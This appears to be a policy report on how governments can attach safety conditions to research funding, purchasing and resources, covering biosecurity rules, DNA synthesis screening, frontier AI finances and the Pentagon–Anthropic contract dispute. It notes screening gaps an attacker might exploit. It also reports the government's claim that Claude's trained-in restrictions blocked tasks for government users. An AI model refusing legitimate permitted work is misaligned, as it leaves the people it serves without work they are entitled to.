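In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called for a six-month halt to recombinant DNA work at the two higher containment levels. To study the problem, it appointed a board of residents that included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand.

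After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 allowing the research under the NIH rules with a few extra restrictions. The council adopted the board's report the next month. The resulting ordinance applied to all recombinant DNA work in the city, so a privately funded company had to follow the same basic rules as a Harvard laboratory with an NIH grant.

Cambridge's binding ordinance evidently did not drive companies away, although any that disliked it could move to the next town. The biotechnology company Biogen set up in Cambridge in the early 1980s, and the city later became one of the industry's main centres worldwide. Cambridge is a favourable case, however, because firms wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, and a town with less to offer might have lost them.

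### A statute that applies whoever pays

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates certain pathogens nationally, much as Cambridge regulated recombinant DNA locally. Congress passed the first law in 1996, after a man with no legitimate need for plague bacteria obtained them by mail order. It mainly regulated transfers between laboratories. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession.

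The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the programme. A laboratory must register before it holds any of several dozen listed agents and toxins, such as Ebola virus and the bacterium that causes anthrax. The FBI checks the people who will have access, and federal inspectors examine the laboratory's safety and security. Possessing a listed agent without registration can be a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The programme has some exemptions, such as for small quantities of some toxins, but private funding does not exempt a laboratory.

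A university therefore cannot escape these rules by giving up its federal grants, and the penalty does not depend on how much public money it would lose. The programme's main limit is that it covers only listed agents. Dengue virus, HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium are not listed, so a private laboratory can work with them without registering. The 2026 High-Risk Policy covers more agents but relies on funding for enforcement, and it leaves the select agent rules in force.

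### The laboratory in Reedley

In December 2022 a code enforcement officer in Reedley, a small city in central California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. The company Prestige Biotech was running an unlicensed laboratory inside. When officials searched the building with a warrant in March 2023, they found nearly 1,000 mice, medical test kits and thousands of containers of biological material. Some labels named pathogens such as HIV and the malaria parasite.

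| Rules | Did they reach the laboratory? |
|---|---|
| City building and fire codes | Yes, they gave local officials grounds to inspect |
| State and county public health powers | Yes, officials used them to close the site and destroy the mice and biological material |
| Federal law on medical devices | Only the test kits; prosecutors charged the operator in October 2023 with selling misbranded kits and making false statements |
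| Select agent rules | They covered private laboratories, but the CDC reported finding no listed agents |
| NIH Guidelines and federal dual-use policies | No, the company had no known federal research funding |

The CDC's conclusion about select agents is less certain than it sounds. A congressional committee that investigated the case criticized the agency for refusing to test the samples and relying on labels, and reported that one freezer was labelled "Ebola".

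Reedley is a strong example of what grant conditions cannot reach, because the operator had no grant to lose. It is weaker evidence that a broader law would have prevented the problem, because the operator already lacked licences he needed and officials found the site by chance. A national registration law for all laboratories that work with human pathogens would have given the authorities a clearer reason to intervene once they knew about the warehouse. To find it earlier, they would have needed another source of information, such as suppliers' records of who was buying pathogens and laboratory animals.

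### Reaching suppliers through their customers

The newest federal biosecurity rule also targets suppliers. A buyer-side condition requires publicly funded buyers to purchase only from suppliers who meet a safety standard. It can influence a company that has never received a grant, because it wants to keep selling to customers who have. Government purchases of AI could in principle work similarly.

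Laboratories often order synthetic DNA online. Screening an order means comparing the requested sequence with known dangerous ones and checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces screening to private companies, which developed software for it in the mid-2000s. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) then told federal agencies to make their research grantees buy only from suppliers that followed its practices. President Trump's May 2025 order on biological research directed officials to revise or replace that framework.

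The replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), appeared on November 5, 2026. It will require anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from "Adherent Suppliers". The health department will keep a public list of these suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

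The 2024 framework relied mainly on suppliers to declare that they met the standard. Under NSTM-6, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, will test the screening services that suppliers use. Suppliers must also report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The requirements take effect in stages, the last in October 2027.

The penalties fall on the buyers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that violators face much the same penalties as under the 2026 High-Risk Policy, including up to five years without federal funding. A supplier that doesn't qualify can stay in business, but its federally funded customers have to buy elsewhere.

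Suppose a supplier makes $10 million a year in profit and would have to spend $2 million a year to qualify. If federally funded customers provide 75% of the profit, the supplier risks losing $7.5 million and has good reason to qualify. If they provide 10%, it risks only $1 million and would do better to give up those customers. The break-even point on these assumed figures is 20%. A supplier with only private customers would lose no profit by not qualifying, and qualifying would add $2 million to its costs.

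Suppliers with both publicly funded and private customers must also decide whether to screen private orders. According to NTI, the policy does not require them to, although the text "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders". Screening everyone may be easier than running two systems, especially once the software and staff are in place. But a private customer who wants a cheaper or faster service can switch to a company that does not screen. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) has warned that the market already favours companies that avoid the cost of screening.

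Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, hopes the policy will lead companies to screen all their customers. He also pointed out that it covers only orders for DNA at least 50 units long, so an attacker might buy many shorter pieces from different suppliers and join them. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, also reports that Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins biosecurity expert who criticized the gain-of-function policy, noted that the new rules leave many existing benchtop machines in use and that there are other ways to modify DNA.

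Gronvall was also concerned that the policy applies only within the United States. But foreign suppliers will have to qualify to sell to US grantees, so Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the US market could spread screening abroad without an international agreement. This is most plausible for large exporters. A company that sells only in its home country has no more reason to comply than an American supplier with only private customers.

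### How much of biology depends on federal money

The strength of a buyer-side condition depends on how much suppliers earn from funded customers. A common estimate, associated with Tom Inglesby, the director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, is that about three-quarters of US customers for synthetic DNA are federally funded. But the centre's own briefing papers estimate that 75% of life-sciences *research* is federally funded, and they don't give the share of DNA customers or sales that this represents.

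Federally funded customers' share of sales could be much smaller than their share of the customer base. If 75 university laboratories with federal grants each spend $1,000 on DNA, and 25 companies without grants each spend $9,000, the laboratories are three-quarters of the customers but account for only a quarter of the sales. A supplier deciding whether to qualify would care about the share of sales.

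Even as an estimate of research funding, 75% looks too high if it includes industry, because American drug companies together spend more on research and development each year than NIH does. It is more plausible as a rough figure for academic biology.

The first premise depends on who funds the dangerous part of biology. Most drug development does not involve making a pathogen more harmful, and companies usually have little commercial reason to do so. The federal government funded the bird flu experiments that started the gain-of-function controversy. The premise therefore holds better for gain-of-function research than for biology as a whole.

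Some risky research is privately funded, and one such project can matter even if nearly all the other risky work has public funding. Researchers at the University of Alberta in Canada reconstructed horsepox virus, an extinct relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered commercially. Tonix, a New York drug company that hoped to develop a vaccine, funded the project. The researchers published their method in 2018, and critics warned that it could help someone recreate smallpox.

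Experts estimate that 20% of DNA orders still go unscreened, according to *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Screening 80% of orders is a good result if the aim is to catch careless purchases by ordinary laboratories, but someone planning an attack can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

### Proposals for privately funded biology

Grant conditions cannot close these gaps, and the 2026 High-Risk Policy acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would require a statute. The U.S. Government plans to have a working group of federal agencies explore regulations, legislation and other ways to manage the risks, including those of privately funded research, but the policy gives the group no deadline.

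In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) similarly concluded that no single federal law enforces biosafety and biosecurity beyond the Select Agent Program, according to a summary by Legis1 (2026), a political news service. Some laws cover parts of the problem, as the medical device charges in Reedley show, but none is a general safety regime for private laboratories.

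NTI (2025) has proposed that Congress create a national agency for bioscience and biotechnology, partly to close the gaps in oversight of dual-use research. Such an agency could have authority over both private and public laboratories, but it would also need workable definitions. A funding agency can tell an applicant to ask for advice about a borderline experiment and withhold the money until the answer is clear, but a criminal ban has to give people fair notice of what is illegal. Congress therefore could not safely copy the policy's phrases "substantial risk" and "significant negative societal consequences" without making them more precise.

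DNA synthesis is an easier place to start because a law could regulate a fairly small number of suppliers instead of every laboratory. Such a law also has industry support. Leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed the June 2026 open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organize the letter. Companies that already screen have a commercial interest in the law because it would impose the same costs on their competitors. That is no reason to reject it, but Hopkins warns that established companies could also shape the rules to suit themselves.

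Two main bills are before Congress. S. 3741, introduced in the Senate on January 29, 2026, would require the Commerce Department to write regulations on the security of DNA synthesis, according to AIP's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). Neither had become law by mid-November.

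The House has passed a milder bill, H.R. 3029, which would support the development of voluntary screening standards. *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, from the House Science Committee, promotes the bill as a way to strengthen biosecurity "without regulation". Better standards would help suppliers that want to screen, but they would not give a supplier with only private customers a new reason to screen.

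NTI wants the sponsors of S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 to combine the bills into one law that covers all suppliers, whether or not their customers receive federal money. It hopes the law will pass early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will expire and have to be reintroduced.

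## Who pays for frontier AI, and how much of it is public money

The argument's fourth premise is that frontier AI developers do not need public money. The 2026 figures strongly support this premise for research grants. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invest more in two days than federal agencies outside defence spend on AI research in a year. The premise is weaker for tax breaks, electricity and other indirect support.

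### What the companies spend, earn and raise

Capital spending is money for long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the four companies' forecasts for 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, for a total of $720–740 billion. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of this is for AI, since the totals include Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud services.

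OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put the company's annualized revenue (its current pace of sales extended over a full year) at about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months before.

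OpenAI still depends on investors. Its losses grew in the third quarter even on the company's adjusted measure (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). It raised $122 billion in March and began another round in the autumn at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors had put $11 billion into this round by November 6 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*) and $15 billion by November 12 (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). OpenAI has also committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres, over 13 times its annualized revenue.

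Anthropic published detailed accounts for the first time in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that revenue rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, from $1.2 billion in the same period of 2025. The company also recorded a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes it had issued to investors, which can convert into shares. Its operating loss was $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used.

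Anthropic's share sale closed on November 20. The company received about $91.6 billion from the public offering, before fees, and sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026). It had already raised $65 billion in May.

### The public side of the comparison

Federal agencies outside defence spend about $3 billion a year on AI research and development, according to their 2024 and 2025 budget figures. The Defense Department requested a further $1.8 billion for AI in 2025. In November, Anthropic raised more than 20 times the combined annual total.

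Capital spending and research budgets measure different things, so it is fairer to compare research spending with research spending. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024, and another $2 billion on running its models for users. The estimated $5 billion is more than civilian federal agencies spent on all their AI research that year.

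Companies also own most of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that their share had risen from 40% in 2019 to 80%. The estimate is based on a sample covering perhaps 10–20% of global capacity, so the exact share is uncertain.

The main public programme that gives university researchers access to computing is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) has run as a pilot since January 2024. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years. Even at that level, its yearly budget would be about 0.06% of what the four companies plan to invest in 2026.

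Public money makes up a far larger share of research funding in the life sciences than in frontier AI. NIH has about $48 billion a year, and the members of the main US drug industry association spend roughly $100 billion on research and development. NIH alone provides about a third of the combined total, and its share of academic research funding is much higher.

| | Amount or share | Date |
|---|---|---|
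| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | 2026, forecast in October |
| OpenAI's March funding round | $122 billion | 2026 |
| Anthropic's proceeds from its November share sales | $117.6 billion | 2026 |
| Anthropic's revenue | $16.3 billion | January to June 2026 |
| OpenAI's revenue | $10 billion | July to September 2026 |
| Federal AI research outside defence | About $3 billion a year | 2024 and 2025 budgets |
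| Proposed budget for NAIRR | $2.6 billion over six years | January 2023 |
| NIH budget | About $48 billion a year | 2025 |
| Companies' share of AI supercomputing power worldwide | 80% | 2025 |
| Federal share of US university research in all fields | About 55% | 2023 |

### One condition, two recipients

Suppose a federal agency offers research grants on the condition that recipients let an outside safety panel spend a month examining each new AI model before its release. The model described earlier in this report shows why this condition might bind a university laboratory but not Anthropic.

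For Anthropic, the main cost is the delay. Its revenue averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. If delaying one major release by a month loses it a tenth of a month's revenue, the delay costs $270 million. Adding $20 million for the review itself brings the yearly cost of complying, C, to $290 million. Assume the agency offers a generous $100 million a year, a violator would lose three years of grants, and the yearly chance of being caught and punished is 5%.

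The university laboratory receives $2 million a year in federal grants and faces the same penalty. It sells nothing, so a delay costs it no revenue, although another group might publish before one of its doctoral students does. Assume complying takes $50,000 of staff time.

| | Anthropic | University AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| G, public money per year | $100 million | $2 million |
| C, cost of complying per year | $290 million | $50,000 |
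| L, loss if caught | $300 million | $6 million |
| p × L, expected loss | $15 million | $300,000 |
| Result | Declines the money | Takes the money and obeys |

The laboratory's grant is worth 40 times what the condition costs it, though the grant is only a fiftieth the size of Anthropic's. The agency would have to offer Anthropic more than $290 million a year, about a tenth of all civilian federal AI research funding, to make the grant worth taking. Even then, Anthropic would have a financial reason to comply with the condition only if it stood to lose more than $5.8 billion, nearly two years of that total.

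If the agency required only reports of serious safety incidents, and these cost Anthropic $2 million a year to prepare, the company would gain both by accepting the $100 million and by complying with the condition. A grant might therefore persuade a frontier developer to share information, but it could not persuade one to accept a delay that hurts sales. If the panel could block a release, the cost of complying, C, might be billions of dollars.

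### Stanford's ethics condition on AI grants

Since 2020, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI has withheld its grants from successful applicants until they complete an Ethics and Society Review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, who designed the process, explain in *ESR* (2021) that most AI research at the university does not need approval from the committee that protects human volunteers. That committee considers risks to the people in a study and may not weigh the research's long-range effects on society. But AI researchers still need funding, which Bernstein and colleagues call "a rare moment of institutional leverage in the university".

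Applicants submit a statement with their proposal, describing the project's risks to society and the design choices that would reduce them. The institute judges scientific merit first and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund to a faculty panel. At least two panelists from different fields read each one and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel clears the less worrying projects and asks the other applicants to respond, sometimes more than once. It then makes a recommendation to the institute, which makes the final decision.

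One large project planned to build AI tutors. The panel asked which students the training data would represent, whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and whether the tutors might neglect students likely to drop out. In response, the researchers committed to designing the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present and testing them with diverse groups of students.

The panel was more lenient with a project on analysing satellite images. The researchers acknowledged that authoritarian governments could use their models for surveillance, but argued that such governments already had better data. Panel members objected that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it. They suggested further precautions, but cleared the project without requiring the researchers to reply.

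In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for changes or further explanation from all six large projects and from ten of the 35 smaller ones, and eventually supported every project. Researchers from 23 of the smaller projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. All the respondents were willing to go through the review again.

By November 2024, the review had covered over 160 proposals and $67 million in AI research funding, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the NSF. The most common concerns were bias, raised in 80% of the institute's projects, and deliberate misuse, raised in 61%. One team that wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic realized that others could use its tool to design poisons. The researchers found existing guidance inadequate and went back to the panel, which began developing a framework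 for addressing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

The survey is weak evidence that the condition made research safer. It recorded what researchers believed about their own designs, a third of the teams did not answer, and nobody had measured researchers' attitudes beforehand. Some said they had applied to the programme because of the review, so they may have been unusually receptive to it. The panel refused no projects, but that may have been because researchers fixed the serious problems or because the panel was reluctant to turn down colleagues, as critics suspect of biosafety committees.

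The process also depends on scarce faculty time. David Magnus, one of its founders, said in a Q&A with the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences that scale is the biggest challenge, because reviewing 35 or 40 proposals is very different from reviewing 400 or 4,000. The NSF would face the same problem if it followed the group's advice to consider possible harm to society in its own grant reviews.

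Public funders already ask applicants about their work's effects on society, but mainly about the benefits. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out that this gives scientists little incentive to volunteer information about possible harms. In a British experiment, nanoscience researchers had to list risks with their grant applications, and most wrote about fairly minor ones such as laboratory safety. Stanford's panel partly avoids this problem because, before the money arrives, outsiders can raise risks that the applicants left out.

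Stanford's condition applies only to proposals for particular grants, whereas the NIH Guidelines apply across a whole institution, so a professor who dislikes the Stanford panel's questions could look for another funder. The condition also involves very little money by the standards of frontier AI. Anthropic took in about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, more than all the AI research funding Stanford's review had covered by late 2024. The review is good evidence that a funder can get academic AI researchers to think about risks early, but it is almost no evidence about how a company that can do without the grant would respond.

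### Tax breaks, electricity and past research

Grants are only a small part of public support for AI companies, as critics of the fourth premise can point out. Governments also help through tax rules, cheap land, electricity supply and decades of earlier research, and some of this support is worth far more than a grant. Such support gives government leverage only if officials can still withdraw it and can legally make it conditional on safety.

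Federal tax law lets a company deduct the full cost of new computer equipment in the year it starts using it. Congress made this rule permanent in 2025. For a company that buys $100 billion of servers, deducting the full cost at once instead of evenly over five years is worth about $1.9 billion, assuming a 21% tax rate and 5% interest. That is well over half of what civilian agencies spend on AI research in a year. A company with no taxable profit gains much less at first, so the rule helps Google more than a loss-making developer. However, cheaper data centres may lower the rents that developers pay.

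Congress can attach conditions to a tax break. Under a 2022 law, a company that claims a tax credit for building a chip factory may have to repay it if the company significantly expands chipmaking in China within ten years. A similar law could reserve the faster deduction for data centres whose AI customers meet a safety standard. But tax officials could not add such a condition on their own, and they have no expertise in judging AI models. A Congress willing to pass the law could also regulate developers directly, without giving them the option of paying more tax instead.

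States and towns offer their own incentives. More than 30 states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax, and many local governments reduce property taxes for years under a signed agreement. They can make new agreements conditional on safety, but they generally cannot rewrite old ones, and they compete for projects. Biotechnology companies wanted to be in Cambridge, but developers can build a data centre for training models wherever there is land and power, so a state that asked for much more than its neighbours would probably lose the project.

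Electricity is a better candidate because developers often cannot get enough of it quickly. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, needed approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, for a 150-megawatt supply to its Memphis data centre, and received it in November 2024. A public utility has the most leverage before it connects a customer, but a rich customer can work around a slow utility, as xAI did by running gas turbines at the site before the approval. Utilities also have duties to serve customers fairly, and a state regulator that sets electricity rates may have no authority to refuse power because of what an AI model might do.

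Past research funding gives government almost no leverage over frontier AI today. Public grants supported much of the early work on neural networks and trained many of the scientists whom AI companies now employ, but agencies cannot withdraw published ideas or completed training. Patents could be an exception, but no publicly funded patent is as important to frontier AI as Stanford's patents were to gene splicing. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017, and other developers built on their paper.

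### When a small public resource matters

Another objection is that budget share is the wrong measure of leverage. A company with plenty of money may still lack something it cannot buy quickly. If government controls that resource, it could have strong influence over the company while funding a tiny part of its work.

Computing has been scarce in this sense. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites Anthropic's filing, which states that demand for computing has historically exceeded the available capacity. Microsoft had the money, but it lowered its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion in October because capacity it expected from other companies was delayed, according to Fitzgerald.

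If public help let Anthropic open a large data centre a year early and earn an extra $4 billion in profit, G in the model would be $4 billion, even if the help cost taxpayers very little. That is far more than the $290 million cost of the release review, so Anthropic would have good reason to accept the condition.

However, Anthropic might stop complying once the data centre is running, because the government could then punish a violation only if it still had something to take away. If a violation carried a 5% chance that the government would cut off the supply, costing Anthropic two years of that extra profit, the expected loss would be $400 million, and complying would still be cheaper. If the approval were permanent, a violation would not put that profit at risk.

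Frontier AI developers could run short of private money. OpenAI has committed to buying far more computing than its current revenue could cover, so it would be in trouble if investors lost confidence. In November 2025 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal guarantee for data-centre loans, though the company quickly said it was not seeking one. A developer that needed such a guarantee to survive might accept burdensome safety rules in return, but the government's leverage could be brief. US banks that took emergency government money in the financial crisis of 2008–2009 accepted limits on executive pay, and several of the stronger ones hurried to repay the money, partly to escape those limits.

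The fourth premise therefore holds for research grants, but not for every public resource. The government's best opportunities probably lie in physical resources such as power and sites, but their value depends on shortages that companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to end.

A safety condition on such a resource would also have to cover the developer's whole institution, not only the work that directly uses the resource. Otherwise, a developer could serve its customers on publicly supported machines and move its riskiest training to private ones. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it can move between research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan calculates from one developer's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its computing spending went to something other than serving paying customers.

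## Government as a customer of AI companies

A purchase condition is a term that a supplier accepts in order to sell to the government. Some conditions cover only the product being sold, such as a requirement that a chatbot for federal staff keep their data private. Others cover the supplier's conduct beyond that sale. For example, in 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, changed its contract rules to carry out a presidential order under which agencies should not do business with contractors that engage in racially discriminatory diversity programmes.

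The NIH Guidelines apply across a whole institution, and a condition in a government contract has similar reach only if it applies to the whole company. A developer can meet a condition that covers only the product the government buys by giving federal users a separate version of its model, without changing what it trains or sells to others. A requirement to let outsiders test every new model before release would also cover the developer's private business.

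### The current purchasing rules

On April 3, 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda on federal AI that replaced the previous administration's guidance, according to the Department of Energy (2026). The first, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. It requires agencies, not developers, to test systems that could seriously affect people's rights or safety and assess the likely effects before using them. The second, M-25-22, covers purchasing, including data protection and dependence on a single vendor.

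In December, OMB's director added a third memorandum, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It requires agencies to write two principles into every new contract for a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. The model must answer factual questions truthfully, and its developer must not deliberately build in partisan judgments that users have not asked for. Agencies must also ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy and for documents such as a model card, which summarizes a model's training, known risks and test results. The memorandum exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

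GSA has turned some of this into standard contract language. Its final clause took effect on October 19, 2026, though formal rulemaking has not yet followed. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause applies when the government buys AI and generally excludes tools that contractors use internally.

| Term | Where it appears | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
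| Truthfulness and political neutrality | OMB memorandum | Accuracy and freedom from political bias |
| Reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective | GSA clause | Accuracy |
| Limits on who may handle government data | GSA clause | Privacy and security |
| Notice within seven days of a change that materially weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or degrades performance | GSA clause | Partly safety |
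| Government tests for safety, bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content" | GSA clause | Partly safety |
| Government right to stop using the model at any time | GSA clause | Control over the product, including for safety |

The safety terms that Will describes give agencies information and let them stop using a model. A developer can still weaken its guardrails if it reports the change within a week. An agency might learn from its own tests that a model gives dangerous advice, but the clause does not set a level of safety the model must meet before anyone else can buy it.

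The political terms are narrower than in earlier drafts. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. An agency could use such a vague phrase to reject a vendor for political reasons, and an equally vague safety term could be misused in the same way.

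### How much of developers' revenue comes from government

In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million (AiSeek, *Anthropic Seeks En Banc Review*, 2026). If the Pentagon had spent the full amount evenly over two years, it would have paid $100 million a year. That was about 4% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2025, but only 0.3% a year later. The government became a much less important customer because Anthropic's other business grew.

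A rough calculation suggests that federal staff could not provide a large share of AI companies' revenue even if all of them used AI. The government has about 2 million civilian employees and 1.3 million active-duty troops. A $30 monthly subscription for each would cost about $1.2 billion a year, or about 1.4% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, which was running at roughly $83 billion a year in 2026. Heavy use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could cost much more than a subscription. But in August 2025 both companies offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a nominal $1, which suggests that they wanted government users for reasons other than immediate revenue.

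Some AI suppliers depend far more on government customers than frontier developers do. Palantir, which makes data analysis software, earned more than half of its 2024 revenue from government. It would therefore have a stronger reason than a frontier developer to comply with conditions attached to government purchases.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract terms barred the military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted these limits removed and reportedly issued an ultimatum that Anthropic allow Claude to be used for "all lawful purposes", according to the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic refused.

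On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave those already using it six months to phase it out. Anthropic sued in March, and Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California temporarily blocked the measures later that month.

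Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 and barred the administration from enforcing the measures. Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026) reported that she found the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for refusing to allow the two uses, and that Hegseth's action was "arbitrary and capricious". Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reported that she thought the designation was not based on a credible threat and punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing the government's negotiating position.

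The Pentagon had also excluded Claude under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the exclusion by two votes to one on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The Act lets an agency bar a supplier from its contracts and from subcontracts for work done for the agency, but it does not support Hegseth's broader threat against all commercial activity.

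Much of the case depends on what counts as a supply-chain risk, which the Act defines as the risk that someone will sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product to disrupt or deny its use. Anthropic had openly told its customer about the limits. In its petition for a rehearing, the company objects that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the Pentagon did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

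The government argues that a military customer has to know whether a tool will work when needed. The majority accepted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. On the constitutional question, the majority held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company favoured more AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

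The concern about reliability is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy a different model. An officer planning an operation should not have to wonder whether the software will refuse an order, and the elected government, not a software company, should decide how the military fights. But it is a weaker reason to treat Anthropic like a saboteur, because the Pentagon could have ended the contract and told its contractors which tasks must not depend on Claude. These alternatives also matter legally, since the Act requires a finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The majority nevertheless found ample support for the Pentagon's view that letting its staff or contractors keep using Claude in its systems was a national security risk.

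Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20.

### Why losing the contract did not move Anthropic

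Anthropic kept its two limits even though it lost the Pentagon as a customer. By then the contract was such a small part of Anthropic's revenue that the company could easily absorb the loss, and its November share offering went ahead while the appeals ruling was still in force.

This is good evidence that the Pentagon's own purchases gave it little leverage over a frontier developer. It is weaker evidence about whether developers would reject a modest safety condition. Anthropic regarded the limits as important, so it had more than financial reasons to keep them, while a duty to report incidents might be only a small burden. The company also did not know in February that the courts would limit the damage. Amazon and Google work for the military and supply Anthropic with computing. If Hegseth had been able to enforce a ban on all commercial activity, Anthropic could have lost the data centres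 it needs to run Claude.

### Why a buyer may want fewer safeguards

The Pentagon used its power as a buyer to try to remove restrictions that the developer had chosen. GSA briefly proposed something similar for other agencies. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, would have given the government a licence to use AI systems "for any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred systems from refusing requests because of the developer's "discretionary policies", although developers would not have had to retrain their models. The draft also gave agencies the right to test for safety and to be told if guardrails were weakened, so GSA wanted to keep some safeguards and control others itself.

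GSA published a revised draft for comment in June (GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026)). By then it had pulled back from the broad licence, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause still overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A developer that wants to limit how agencies use its model must therefore check that the limit doesn't conflict with the clause.

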